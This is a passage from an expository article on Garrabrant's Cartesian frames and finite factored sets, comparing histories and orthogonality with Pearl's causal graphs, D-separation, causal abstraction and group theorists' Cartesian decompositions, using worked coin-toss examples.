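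The paper contrasts Cartesian frames with social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences. Kenneth Arrow's theorem, for example, shows that no rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking can satisfy certain reasonable conditions at once. In social choice theory, the individuals and the group rank the same alternatives, whereas in Cartesian frames a group can have options that none of its members has, as when Jack and Kate together decide both their votes. The paper suggests that this may help answer whether rational individuals can form an irrational group, because one could apply the same standard, such as maximizing expected utility, to the group and to its members.

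### What the framework leaves out

The framework can't yet express that standard. It has no probabilities over environments, so it can't be used to state that an agent maximizes expected utility, and the paper lists this as future work. The framework also lacks a theory of utility, though the paper describes this as likely to be easier to add and presents the snack example as a start. Both are needed to address questions raised in the paper's introduction, such as how sensitive a group's success is to members with different values.

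The algebra of subagents is also undeveloped. "Cartesian Frames" leaves open whether a given frame can generate a set of subagents that is closed under useful operations, and what structure such a set would have. It also suggests building a version of the theory on category theory from the beginning and studying the link with linear logic more closely.

*Time in Cartesian Frames* also raises a problem with logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows. An AI may be unsure whether a particular number is prime. A frame with a column for each answer has to include both as possible worlds, even though only one is logically possible. Garrabrant calls extending the framework to such cases a major open problem.

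## Causal graphs and the trouble with deterministic variables

Garrabrant objects that Pearl's causal graphs need a list of variables to start from, and that they work badly when some variables are exact functions of others. Researchers in Pearl's group were writing about exact functions by 1988, and they and others have since proposed several remedies. Some of these work better than Garrabrant's criticism suggests.

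### Reading independence off a graph

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow for each direct influence, and its arrows never form a loop. Slides from MIRI illustrate Pearl's theory with five variables. The season affects whether a sprinkler runs and whether it rains, both of these affect whether the pavement is wet, and wetness affects whether it is slippery.

The parents of a variable are the nodes with arrows into it. A probability distribution factorizes over the graph if the joint probability is the product of each variable's probability given its parents:

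P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

If all five variables have two values, a full table of joint probabilities takes 31 separate numbers, but the product takes only 11.

The graph also shows which variables are independent. Influence can pass along a path through three kinds of junction:

| Junction | Example | Middle variable unknown | Middle variable known |
|---|---|---|---|
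| **Chain** | rain → wet → slippery | open | blocked |
| **Fork** | sprinkler ← season → rain | open | blocked |
| **Collider** | sprinkler → wet ← rain | blocked | open |

A collider works the opposite way from the other two. If you know the pavement is wet and the sprinkler was off, you can conclude that it rained. Learning that the pavement is slippery has a similar effect, because slipperiness is evidence of wetness.

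A set L of variables d-separates two other variables if it blocks every path between them, whichever way the arrows point. A path is open only if each collider on it is in L or has a descendant in L, and every other node on it is outside L. In the example, the season d-separates the sprinkler from rain, but the season and slipperiness together do not, because including slipperiness opens the path through the collider.

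*d-Separation* (Geiger, Verma and Pearl, 2013, the online copy of a 1989 paper) gives the main theorem about d-separation. L d-separates J from K if and only if J and K are independent given L in every distribution that factorizes over the graph. d-separation is therefore sound, since every independence it implies holds in all these distributions, and complete, since it implies every independence they all share. A particular distribution can still have more independences.

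### From independences to arrows

Causal discovery tries to infer a causal graph from the independences in the data. It assumes that every d-separation in the graph is an independence in the data (the Markov condition) and that every independence in the data is a d-separation in the graph (faithfulness). Without faithfulness, a graph with an arrow between every two variables would fit any data.

Faithfulness can fail when two influences cancel. Suppose exercise lowers weight directly but also raises appetite, which raises weight. In a linear model of this kind from *Since Faithfulness Fails* (2025), the covariance between the first and last variables is a₁₃ + a₁₂a₂₃, where each a is an arrow's strength. If the two arrows through appetite have strength 1 and the direct arrow has strength −1, the covariance is zero, and exercise and weight look unrelated. If the direct arrow instead has strength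 −0.9, the dependence returns. Researchers usually consider such coincidences rare enough to ignore. For networks of two-valued variables, *From probability to causality in probabilistic logic programming* (2026) cites a proof that the probabilities violating faithfulness have measure zero, just as a curve drawn on a sheet of paper has zero area.

With both assumptions, discovery can proceed in three steps:

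1. Join two variables by an edge unless some set of the other variables makes them independent.
2. Wherever two unjoined variables share a neighbour, check whether the set that separated them contains the neighbour. If it doesn't, the neighbour is a collider, and both arrows point into it.
3. Orient any other edge that would create a new collider or a loop if it pointed the other way.

In the pavement example, the first step finds the five edges. The season alone separates the sprinkler from rain, so wetness is a collider, with arrows from both. The edge between wetness and slipperiness must then point to slipperiness, or there would be another collider at wetness. The two edges at the season remain undirected. The original graph fits the data, but a graph in which the sprinkler determines the season and the season determines the rain fits them just as well.

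A collider needs at least three variables. Suppose X is 1 half the time, and Y is 1 with probability 0.8 when X is 1 and 0.4 when X is 0. The same joint probabilities arise if Y is 1 with probability 0.6, and X is then 1 with probability 2/3 when Y is 1 and 1/4 when Y is 0. Any joint distribution of two variables can be factorized in either order, so independence tests can't distinguish X → Y from Y → X, or from a hidden common cause. Garrabrant can sometimes infer an order here by considering other partitions of the same four possibilities.

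### Determinism inside Pearl's theory

Pearl's theory already contains deterministic functions. In a structural causal model, each variable is a function of its parents and of a background variable that stands for everything else affecting it. In the simplest version, the background variables are independent of one another. For example, let U be a random number between 0 and 1. If X is 1, then Y is 1 when U is below 0.8, and if X is 0, then Y is 1 when U is below 0.4. Given X, all the randomness in Y comes from U. An intervention replaces a variable's function with a constant.

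*Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) explains that when there are no loops, the functions can be composed into a single deterministic map from the background variables to the observed ones. This gives the same two-layer graph that one can draw for a factored set, with the background variables as factors. A difficulty arises when an observed variable has no background variable of its own, because it is then an exact function of other observed variables.

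### Garrabrant's two objections

In the slides, Garrabrant calls Pearl's approach "cheating" because starting with a given collection of variables hides much of the work. One example is a doctor who misidentifies a symptom and then reasons from the wrong variables. Using every partition of the set of possibilities avoids having to choose variables, but it is open to the second objection, about exact functions.

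In the interview with Filan, Garrabrant described this problem mainly as a failure of causal graphs to deal with abstraction. A coarse description is an exact function of a finer one. Filan gave the example of a Go player who imagines what will follow a move. If the imagined result is a function of the actual result, one would draw arrows from the actual result to the imagined one, from the imagined result to the move, and from the move back to the actual result. Causal graphs don't allow this loop. Garrabrant replied that a coarse description should come no later than a finer description of the same thing, so any arrow between them should run from coarse to fine.

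Garrabrant argued that exact functions matter in practice even though real predictions are often wrong. A high-level model, he said, can treat two calculators as always agreeing, although real calculators can break.

### A mean and a noisy light

The 2024 work on factored space models supports this objection with the example of a vector X, its mean Y and a noisy effect Z of the mean. In a small version, X is two random bits, so Y is 0, 1/2 or 1, and Z is a light that comes on with probability 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 respectively.

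Once you know the mean, knowing the digits doesn't help you predict whether the light is on, so X and Z are independent given Y. The digits determine the mean, so Y and Z are independent given X. But Y and Z are not unconditionally independent, because the light is on half the time overall and 90% of the time when the mean is 1.

These facts violate the intersection axiom, which is that if Z is independent of X given Y, and independent of Y given X, then Z is independent of X and Y together. *Conditional Independence and Its Representations* (Pearl, Geiger and Verma, 1989) states the axiom for distributions that give every combination of values a positive probability. This example doesn't meet that condition, because the digits 11 never occur with a mean of 0. D-separation obeys the axiom in every graph, so no causal graph has exactly the independences in this example, even if we add hidden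 variables.

A discovery algorithm that assumes faithfulness would wrongly conclude here that the light has nothing to do with the digits or their mean. It would remove the edge between the digits and the light because Y separates X from Z, and the edge between the mean and the light because X separates Y from Z.

Y and Z remain independent given X however you change the probabilities of the digits or the light, so the usual defence, that violations of faithfulness are rare coincidences, doesn't apply. *From probability to causality in probabilistic logic programming* describes the same pattern in a chain A → B → C where B is a deterministic function of A.

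Pearl and colleagues acknowledged in 1989 that many distributions have no graph that matches all their independences. They settled for graphs whose d-separations all correspond to independences in the distribution, even if the distribution has other independences too. The graph X → Y → Z meets this weaker standard and is adequate for prediction, but causal discovery needs a graph that matches all the independences.

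### D-separation with a capital D

A graph can represent the independences in this example if it marks Y as deterministic. *Causal Networks* (2013), the online copy of a 1988 paper by Verma and Pearl, describes an extension of d-separation for such graphs. Pearl and colleagues call the extended rule D-separation and report that it is sound and complete for graphs with functional dependencies.

The rule treats a variable as known if you can work out its value from the variables you already know. *Bayes-Ball* (2013) defines this step by step, counting a deterministic variable as determined once all its parents are known or determined. In *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models*, Mooij (2026) proves that D-separation given a set L is the same as ordinary d-separation given L and everything L determines. He credits the AI programming tool Claude Code with noticing the equivalence.

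The example can be drawn as the graph X → Y → Z, where X is the digits, Y is the mean, marked as a function of X, and Z is the light. Knowing the digits fixes the mean, so the mean is D-separated from the light. Knowing the mean blocks the path from the digits to the light. With nothing known, every path is open. D-separation therefore gives exactly the independences in the example. The claim that no causal graph can represent them is true only for graphs that don't mark deterministic nodes, and the method of marking them dates from 1988.

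But D-separation accounts for determinism only when parents determine their children. Suppose that the light comes first and is on half the time. A machine then picks a mean of 0, 1/2 or 1, with probabilities 0.05, 0.5 and 0.45 if the light is on, and 0.45, 0.5 and 0.05 if it is off. It then picks two digits with that mean, choosing at random between 01 and 10 when the mean is 1/2. The joint probabilities are the same as before, but the causal graph is now Z → Y → X, and the mean is a function of its child, the pair of digits. D-separation doesn't show that the mean and the light are independent given the digits. The only three-node graph that matches all the independences is still X → Y → Z, so anyone who infers the causal order by looking for a matching graph will get it backwards.

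This limitation matters for Garrabrant, whose treatment of Newcomb's problem puts the coarse version of a choice before the detailed one.

The completeness theorem still holds, because it concerns only what follows from each deterministic variable being some function of its parents. D-separation doesn't use the function itself. For example, if the variables are two coin tosses and whether they match, any two determine the third, but D-separation captures only that the coins determine the match. If the third variable were instead whether both coins landed heads, knowing its value and that the first coin landed tails wouldn't determine the second coin. A rule that covers such cases has to use the specific function, and partitions of a set of possibilities provide this information.

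Chen and Darwiche (2024), in *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies*, also assume only that some function exists. A country determines its driving age, for example, even if the analyst doesn't know the age. They show that knowing such a function exists can let the analyst calculate an intervention's effect from data that would otherwise be insufficient. They also remove deterministic variables from a graph without changing the answers to questions about causal effects. In the first version of the light example, removing the mean correctly leaves an arrow from the digits to the light, but the graph no longer shows that the digits affect the light only through their mean.

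These methods start from an existing graph. Garrabrant told Filan that Pearl's work allows determinism in places, but that inferring causes from data works much worse there. *Complementary strengths of the Neyman-Rubin and graphical causal frameworks* (2025) gives him some support. It lists several ways to handle deterministic variables, but warns that such variables require much care because they may violate the faithfulness assumption of standard discovery algorithms.

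### Equations without a fixed direction

"The mean equals half the sum of the digits" is an equation, and it doesn't specify which side comes first. Mooij's models build on this by using one kind of node for variables and another for equations, with an edge joining each equation to the variables in it. The analyst specifies which variables come from outside the system. An algorithm that goes back to the economist Herbert Simon in 1953 then finds an order for solving the equations, and this order determines the direction of the arrows.

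Mooij's main example is a bathtub in which water flows in and out at the same rate. Outflow equals inflow, outflow is the drain area times the square root of the pressure, and pressure is gravity times depth. Take an inflow of 2, and a drain area and gravity of 1. The outflow is then 2, and the pressure and depth are both 4. There are at least three ways to set the depth to 1, and each replaces a different equation:

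| Way of setting the depth to 1 | Equation replaced | Outflow | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cut the tub down so that it overflows** | outflow equals inflow | 1 | 1 |
| **Disable the drain and reroute the inflow** | outflow depends on pressure | 2 | 1 |
| **Seal the tub at that height, full of water** | pressure depends on depth | 2 | 4 |

An ordinary structural causal model has only one equation for depth, so it can't distinguish these interventions. Mooij's models are more general than structural causal models but less general than causal constraints models, another framework he worked on.

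The equation for the mean can now be solved in either direction. If the digits come from outside, the algorithm solves for the mean. If the light and some noise determine the mean, it solves for the digits using the same equation and another that chooses between 01 and 10. Mooij's models can therefore describe both versions of the light example. His separation rule, however, still treats variables as determined only by earlier ones in the order, so when the light comes first, the rule doesn't show that the mean and the light are independent given the digits. The analyst also has to supply the equations, and Mooij leaves algorithms for learning the structure to future work.

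### Separate models for coarse and fine variables

Causal abstraction keeps coarse and fine variables in separate models and studies the map between them. The abstraction holds if intervening in the detailed model and then simplifying gives the same result as simplifying first and then intervening in the coarse model. In the first version of the light example, setting the digits to 01 or to 10 gives a mean of 1/2, and the light comes on half the time in both cases. The coarse model can therefore replace the digits with their mean.

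The forum post *But where do the variables of my causal model come from* uses total cholesterol as an example of a variable that fails this test. Total cholesterol combines LDL and HDL, which have different effects on heart disease. "Raise total cholesterol" is not a well-defined intervention, because its effect depends on which kind you raise.

*Abstracting Causal Models* shows that procedures for combining detailed variables into coarse ones are instances of a strict form of abstraction. More recent work extends the theory. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) includes a version for counterfactuals (questions about what would have happened otherwise). *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* gives a graphical test for when limited data on the detailed variables is enough to answer a causal question about the coarse ones.

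This remedy deals with abstraction more directly than the others, and it avoids the clash with faithfulness because a variable and its coarse version are never in the same graph. But Garrabrant wants them together so that he can ask how the coarse and detailed versions of a choice are ordered in time, which a map between two models doesn't show.

A related approach groups variables before looking for arrows. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) points out that exact relations inside a group can break faithfulness among its members while faithfulness still holds between the groups. Neighbouring points on a climate map, for example, can have almost identical values. This approach works if all the closely related variables can go in the same group, but however the fifteen partitions of two coin tosses are divided into groups, exact relations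 remain between the groups.

### Learning the variables

Causal representation learning tries to find useful variables in raw data, such as the objects in an image's pixels, so it comes closest to addressing the complaint that causal graphs take their variables as given. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) gives conditions under which an algorithm can recover hidden high-level variables and the causal model connecting them from low-level observations, up to simple changes in how the variables are expressed.

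The conditions can be restrictive. *Learning Sufficient Extensions of Linear Causal Abstractions* (2026) requires that each high-level variable be a weighted sum of low-level variables and that no two high-level variables depend on the same low-level variable. This excludes the pair "first coin" and "do the coins match?", because both depend on the first coin and whether the coins match is not a weighted sum of the two results.

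These methods infer which high-level variables to use, but they still start from a list of low-level ones. Garrabrant starts from a set of observably distinct worlds, without a list of variables. This assumes less, though someone still has to decide which differences count as observable. If worlds are distinguished only by the mean of the digits, no partition of the set can recover the digits.

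## Factorizations, histories and orthogonality

In a bare set of worlds, every partition is a variable, and none is more basic than the rest. A finite factored set adds a choice of a few partitions to serve as components, and every other partition depends on some of these components. Garrabrant defines both time order and unrelatedness by comparing which components two partitions depend on.

The idea continues the work on Cartesian frames, where Garrabrant wanted to derive variables instead of assuming them but still needed someone to supply the partitions that represent a history. The four cells of the umbrella table hold different worlds, so the rows and the columns give two partitions of the set of worlds, and any choice of one row and one column picks out exactly one world. A factorization extends this to any number of partitions and drops the labels "agent" and "environment". In the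 talk that MIRI transcribed, Garrabrant listed a successor to Cartesian frames among the applications that excited him most.

### Four ways to factor a set of four

Garrabrant defines a factorization of a set S as a collection B of partitions of S, which he calls factors. No factor may be trivial, that is, have only one part. If you pick one part from each factor, those parts must share exactly one element of S. If S has finitely many elements, S and B together form a finite factored set, written (S, B).

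"Exactly one" combines two requirements. "At most one" means that the factors together distinguish all the elements. "At least one" means that every combination of values occurs, so no factor restricts another. Bailey, Cameron and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of diagonal groups*, give a pair of partitions of six elements that meets only the first requirement: {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} and {1, 3}, {2, 5}, {4, 6}. The two partitions distinguish all six elements, but some of the nine ways to choose a part from each give parts with no element in common, such as {1, 2} and {4, 6}.

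The results of two coin tosses have four factorizations:

| Factors | Partitions |
|---|---|
| **The whole result** | {00}, {01}, {10}, {11} |
| **First coin, second coin** | {00, 01}, {10, 11} and {00, 10}, {01, 11} |
| **First coin, match** | {00, 01}, {10, 11} and {00, 11}, {01, 10} |
| **Second coin, match** | {00, 10}, {01, 11} and {00, 11}, {01, 10} |

The numbers of parts in the factors have to multiply to the size of the set, so a factorization of the four results of two coin tosses has either one factor with four parts or two factors with two parts each. All the parts of a factor have the same size, since each contains one element for every way of choosing parts from the other factors. "Did both coins land heads?" splits the results into one and three, so it can't be a factor. Only three partitions split the results into two pairs, and any two of these partitions make a factorization.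 All three together don't, because three factors with two parts each would need eight elements.

### Counting factorizations

The number of factorizations of a set with n elements follows from a short argument. Suppose that the factors have n₁, …, nₖ parts. Place the elements in a grid with k dimensions of those lengths, which you can do in n! ways. Two placements give the same factorization if they differ only in how they name the values along each dimension, or in the order of dimensions that have the same length. Dividing by the number of such changes gives

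n! / (n₁! × … × nₖ! × m₁! × … × mᵣ!)

where each m is the number of factors that share a particular size. For sets of six and eight elements:

| Elements | Factor sizes | Calculation | Factorizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **6** | 6 | 720 / 720 | 1 |
| **6** | 2 × 3 | 720 / (2 × 6) | 60 |
| **8** | 8 | 40,320 / 40,320 | 1 |
| **8** | 2 × 4 | 40,320 / (2 × 24) | 840 |
| **8** | 2 × 2 × 2 | 40,320 / (2 × 2 × 2 × 6) | 840 |

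The last row has an extra 3! = 6 in the denominator because three factors have the same size. The totals, 61 and 1,681, match the table Garrabrant published for sets of up to 25 elements.

A set with a prime number of elements has only the trivial factorization, whose single factor puts each element in its own part. Garrabrant's OEIS entry, *The number of factorizations of an n-element set*, describes the sequence as a multiplicative analogue of the Bell numbers, which count partitions. But the Bell numbers grow steadily, from 203 for six elements to 877 for seven, while the number of factorizations falls from 61 to 1.

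This means that adding one world can eliminate every nontrivial factorization. The four umbrella worlds have three, but adding the world in which a meteor strikes makes five worlds, which have none. When Garrabrant infers time from data, he avoids the problem by allowing the observed worlds to be a simplified image of a larger factored set.

Garrabrant said in the 2021 talk that he had also searched the encyclopedia for versions of the sequence without the degenerate cases and found none. Factorizations seemed extremely natural to him, and he thought the notion "hasn't really been studied before", but group theorists had studied it under another name.

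### What a variable depends on

The history of a partition X is the smallest set of factors whose values determine which part of X an element is in. If the factors are the two coins, the history of whether the first coin landed heads contains only the first coin, and the history of whether the coins match contains both. The trivial partition has an empty history because it has only one part.

This definition makes sense only if there is a single smallest set, which needs proof. Suppose that two sets of factors, C and D, are each enough to determine X. We want to show that the factors they share are enough too. Suppose s and t agree on all the shared factors, and let r be the element that matches s on the factors in C and t on all the others. Such an element exists because every combination of values occurs in a factored set. Garrabrant calls the function that builds r the chimera function.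 Since r agrees with s on C, they are in the same part of X. It also agrees with t on all of D, because s and t agree wherever C and D overlap, so r and t are in the same part too. Therefore s and t are in the same part.

The proof fails for a list of variables that constrain one another, such as the first coin, the second coin and the match. The match alone determines itself, and the two coins together also determine it. These two sets of variables have no member in common, and the empty set does not determine the match. The match therefore has no unique history in this list, whereas a factorization guarantees a unique history for every partition of the set.

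### Orthogonal and before

Two partitions X and Y are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common. X is before Y if the history of X is contained in the history of Y, and strictly before Y if the history of Y contains at least one more factor. In *Factored Space Models*, Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) call these relations structural independence and structural time.

The third variable in the coin example is the XOR of the two results, a bit that is 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree. As a partition it is the same as the match. The histories depend on which factorization we choose:

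| Factors | History of the first coin | History of the second coin | History of the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First coin, second coin** | first coin | second coin | both factors |
| **First coin, match** | first coin | both factors | match |
| **Second coin, match** | both factors | second coin | match |
| **The whole result** | the whole result | the whole result | the whole result |

With the two coins as factors, the coins are orthogonal and each is strictly before the match. With the first coin and the match as factors, the first coin is strictly before the second. This second factorization is right if somebody tosses the first coin, decides by a separate random process whether the second should match it, and sets the second coin accordingly. With a single factor, no two of these variables are orthogonal, and each is before the others, but not strictly.

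If X is a coarser version of Y, so that Y determines X, then X is before Y, as Garrabrant wanted for his treatment of Newcomb's problem. But X can also be before Y when Y doesn't determine X. When the coins are the factors, the first coin is before "do the coins match?", even though the answer doesn't determine how the first coin landed. "Do the coins match?" and "did both coins land heads?" have the same history, so each is before the other, although they are different questions.

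Garrabrant's larger example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A fixed rule updates each cell from its own state and those of its eight neighbours. The elements of the set are whole runs of the game, and the factors are the starting states of the cells. The state of a cell after one step has a history of nine starting cells. After two steps the history is a square of 25, so a cell's state after one step is strictly before its state after two. The states of two cells in the same row after one step are orthogonal if the cells are at least three columns apart. If they are two columns apart, their histories share three starting cells.

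Garrabrant compares a history to the past light cone of an event in physics, the region from which a signal could have reached it. The comparison works well here because the factors are all starting conditions. When David Spivak asked from the audience how he knew that the game had this factorization, Garrabrant replied that he had defined it, and that he could have put an "obnoxious number" of others on the same set.

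Although this relation is called "time", it concerns what a variable depends on rather than when anything happens. If you toss one coin on Monday and another on Tuesday, and the two tosses are the factors, neither is before the other. More generally, two orthogonal variables are ordered only if one of them is trivial, because their histories don't overlap, and only an empty history can be contained in one it doesn't overlap.

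Garrabrant and colleagues connect "before" to ordinary time by imagining a process that reveals the factors one after another. If X is before Y, then in whatever order the factors appear, the last factor in the history of X arrives no later than the last factor in the history of Y. They say instead that the value of X will always be determined no later than the value of Y, which isn't quite right. The first coin is strictly before "did both coins land heads?", but if you toss the second coin first and it lands tails, the answer is already no before you toss the first coin.

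### Orthogonality and independence

Orthogonality depends only on the factored set, while independence depends on a probability distribution. The two can be compared using distributions that assign probabilities to each factor's values separately and give each element the product of the probabilities of its factor values. In any such distribution, orthogonal variables are independent because they depend on separate factors, which are independent. But variables can also be independent without being orthogonal.

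Let the two coins be the factors. Suppose that the first lands 0 with probability p and the second lands 0 with probability q. The probability that the first coin lands 0 and the coins match is pq. If the first coin and the match were independent, it would be the probability p multiplied by the probability of a match, which is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). The difference simplifies to

p(1 − p)(2q − 1).

If the second coin is fair, q is 1/2 and the difference is zero, so the first coin and the match are independent. If the second coin lands 0 with probability 51% and the first is fair, the difference is 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.005, so they are dependent. The first coin and the match are not orthogonal in either case, because both histories contain the first coin. The two coins are orthogonal, so they are independent for every p and q.

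*Factored Space Models* uses the same example but biases the wrong coin. It starts with two fair coins, makes the first land 0 with probability 51%, and concludes that the first coin is no longer independent of the XOR. By the formula, the first coin is still independent of the XOR because the second is fair, but the second coin no longer is. The mistake doesn't affect the paper's argument, which requires only that a small change in the probabilities can destroy one independence and leave another intact.

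Orthogonality and independence also combine differently. If Z is orthogonal to X and to Y, it is orthogonal to the pair of them, because the history of a pair is the union of the two histories. Independence doesn't follow this rule. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a message encrypted by XORing it with a string of fair random bits. The message is independent of the random bits and of the encrypted text, but the two together determine it. If the factors are the message and the random bits, the encrypted text depends on both, so it is not orthogonal to the message and the example doesn't break the rule for orthogonality.

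Two variables are independent if neither gives you information about the other, and orthogonal if they have no common source. The encrypted text alone gives you no information about the message, so the two are independent, but they are not orthogonal because the encrypted text was made from the message.

### Time from orthogonality alone

"Before" is defined in terms of histories, but it can also be expressed in terms of orthogonality alone. Garrabrant proved that X is before Y if and only if every variable orthogonal to Y is also orthogonal to X.

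If the history of X is contained in the history of Y, any partition orthogonal to Y is also orthogonal to X, because a history that doesn't overlap with Y's can't overlap with X's. Conversely, suppose the history of X isn't contained in that of Y. Then some factor b is in the history of X but not in that of Y. Since b is itself a partition whose history contains only b, it is orthogonal to Y but not to X.

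With the two coins as factors, only the trivial partition is orthogonal to the match. The trivial partition is orthogonal to every partition, so both coins are before the match. The second coin is orthogonal to the first but not to the match, so the match is not before the first coin.

The proof uses b as a test variable, so it needs all the partitions to be available. If an analyst's list contained only the first coin and the match, no variable on the list would be orthogonal to either, and the rule would place each before the other. Adding the second coin would distinguish them. Garrabrant therefore has a technical reason to work with every partition, besides his complaint that a fixed list may contain the wrong variables.

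We can recover the histories from the order, because the history of X consists of exactly those factors that are before X. Garrabrant calls this a partial justification of the names. He also holds that reading time as a closure property of orthogonality is natural and doesn't depend on factored sets. The lemma shows that the order contains no information beyond the orthogonality relation. Whether such an order should be called time is a philosophical question. The 2024 paper repeats the lemma but leaves the defence of the name outside its scope.

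### Cartesian decompositions

Group theorists had defined factorizations well before 2021. They study permutation groups, which are collections of rearrangements of a set, and often want to know whether the set can be written as a product in a way that every rearrangement in the group preserves. In *Identifying Cartesian decompositions preserved by transitive permutation groups*, Baddeley, Praeger and Schneider begin with one-to-one matchings between a set and a product of smaller sets. They treat two matchings as equivalent if they differ only in the names of the values or the order of the smaller sets. Each class of equivalent matchings corresponds to one set of partitions, and they call this set a Cartesian decomposition.

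The definitions are almost the same:

| Source | Each partition | One part chosen from each partition |
|---|---|---|
| **Garrabrant** | must be nontrivial | a unique element lies in all the chosen parts |
| **Bailey and colleagues** | must have at least two parts | \|p₁ ∩ … ∩ pₙ\| = 1 |
| **Baddeley and colleagues** | no further condition | \|γ₁ ∩ … ∩ γₗ\| = 1 |

For finite sets, Garrabrant's definition and that of Bailey and colleagues are equivalent except when the set has one element or none. *The geometry of diagonal groups* credits the approach to the group theorist L. G. Kovács, who called it a "system of product imprimitivity". *Intransitive Cartesian decompositions preserved by innately transitive permutation groups* also credits him with introducing the concept.

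The group theorists' results also come close to Garrabrant's counts. Bailey and colleagues describe all the rearrangements of an n-element set that preserve a given decomposition, which come from permuting the values of each factor and swapping factors of the same size. The number of these rearrangements is the denominator of the counting formula, so dividing n! by it gives the number of decompositions with those factor sizes. Group theorists didn't need this total because they wanted to know which groups preserve a decomposition.

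Histories are a larger step, but the fact they depend on had also been published. For each set J of factors, Bailey and colleagues take the partition P_J that groups together all elements with the same values on J. They state that P_{J∩K} is the finest partition at least as coarse as both P_J and P_K. Suppose that J and K each determine some variable X. Then X is at least as coarse as both P_J and P_K, so it is at least as coarse as P_{J∩K}, which means that the factors common to J and K also determine X. Garrabrant proves this result with the chimera function.

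Bailey and colleagues use this fact to describe how the partitions P_J fit together. For two coins, the four such partitions are the trivial partition, each coin, and the whole result. The history of P_J is the set J, and one of these partitions is "before" another exactly when it is coarser or equal. Garrabrant also gives a history to the other eleven partitions, including whether the coins match, and it is for these that his order differs from the older one.

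### Orthogonal partitions in experiments

Statisticians who design experiments also use the words "factor" and "orthogonal" for partitions. In an experiment that divides a field into plots, a factor is any variable that groups the plots, such as the row, the column or the fertilizer. *The geometry of diagonal groups* mentions that statisticians know the family of partitions P_J as a completely crossed orthogonal block structure or a complete factorial structure, so they had come across Garrabrant's products too.

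Their orthogonality, however, is a different relation. If each plot has a number, averaging over a partition replaces each number with the average of the numbers in its part. Two partitions are orthogonal if averaging over one and then the other gives the same result in either order, whatever the numbers are.

If the result 00 is assigned the number 4 and the other three are assigned 0, averaging over results with the same first coin gives 2, 2, 0, 0 for 00, 01, 10, 11. Averaging those numbers over results with the same match value then gives 1 everywhere. Averaging in the opposite order gives 2, 0, 0, 2 and then 1 everywhere. The order makes no difference for other numbers either, so the first coin and the match are orthogonal in the statisticians' sense. They are not orthogonal in Garrabrant's sense when the two coins are the factors.

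The two coins and the match form the smallest interesting Latin square, a grid in which each letter appears once in every row and every column:

| | Second coin 0 | Second coin 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **First coin 0** | match | no match |
| **First coin 1** | no match | match |

Statisticians would call any two of the three partitions orthogonal. If two partitions have only the trivial common coarsening, being orthogonal in this sense is equivalent to being independent when every element is equally likely, which here means that both coins are fair. The statisticians' definition therefore includes the coincidental independence that Garrabrant's excludes. It also makes every partition orthogonal to itself, since averaging twice over the same parts gives the same result as averaging once, whereas in a factored set only the trivial partition is orthogonal to itself. Partitions with disjoint histories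 are always orthogonal in the statisticians' sense, so Garrabrant's relation is stricter.

Statisticians also have a condition that rules out the three-way coincidence. Anagnostopoulou-Merkouri, Bailey and Cameron (2024), in *Permutation groups, partition lattices and block structures*, trace how several statisticians arrived at orthogonal block structures. These are families of pairwise orthogonal partitions, each with parts of equal size, that contain the common refinements and coarsenings of their members. In a poset block structure, refining and coarsening must also obey the distributive law, as "and" and "or" do in logic. The family containing both coins and the match breaks this law. The finest common coarsening of the two coins is trivial, so its common refinement with the match is just the match. But the common refinement of either coin with the match is the whole result, so the finest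 common coarsening of those two refinements is also the whole result.

Every poset block structure comes from a product of sets, possibly with some factors nested inside others, as plots are nested inside the blocks of a field. These families therefore also have an underlying product structure, but the statisticians obtain it by leaving out partitions such as the one by whether the two coins match. Garrabrant needs that partition because its orthogonality to one of the coins can show which coin came first.

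## Conditional orthogonality and the theorem linking it to probability

Pearl's methods rely mostly on conditional independence. For example, two tosses of a coin from the bag of biased coins become independent only once you know which coin you drew. To cover such cases, factored sets need a conditional version of orthogonality, which requires a conditional version of history.

### Two coins that match

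The history of X given an event can't be defined as the smallest set of factors that determines X among the outcomes still possible, because there may be no smallest set. Suppose you know that two coins match. The remaining outcomes are 00 and 11, so either coin alone determines how the first coin landed. The set containing only the first coin and the set containing only the second have no factor in common, and the empty set doesn't determine how the first coin landed, so neither set can be replaced by a smaller one contained in both.

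Garrabrant and colleagues solve this by adding a second condition. Let C be the event, J a set of factors and K the remaining factors. Write C_J for the combinations of J-values that occur in C, and C_K for the combinations of K-values. Then J generates X given C if

1. any two elements of C that agree on J are in the same part of X, and
2. C = C_J × C_K, so that every combination in C_J occurs in C together with every combination in C_K.

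The history of X given C is the smallest set that meets both conditions. In *Finite Factored Sets LW transcript with running commentary*, John Wentworth pictures a factored set as a set with a coordinate system attached. Then the second condition requires C to be a rectangle when you plot J along one axis and K along the other. The event that the coins match is a diagonal, so neither coin alone meets the condition. The history of each coin, given that they match, is therefore both coins.

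With the two coins as factors and 1 for heads, the histories are:

| What you know | Possible results | First coin | Second coin | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 00, 01, 10, 11 | first | second | both |
| **The first coin landed tails** | 00, 01 | none | second | second |
| **The coins match** | 00, 11 | both | both | none |
| **The coins did not both land heads** | 00, 01, 10 | both | both | both |

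Knowledge can therefore shrink a history as well as enlarge it. A variable whose value you already know has an empty history.

The definition also keeps factors separate when the event doesn't link them. Rohin Shah's summary of the theory in the Alignment Newsletter gives an example with three bits. If you learn that all three are equal, the history of the first bit is all three factors. If you learn only that the first two are equal, its history is just the first two factors. Unlike in the unconditional case, adding factors to a generating set doesn't always give another generating set. Given that the first two bits are equal, the third factor alone generates the third bit, but the first and third factors together don't, because that set includes the first factor without the second, and the event constrains those two jointly.

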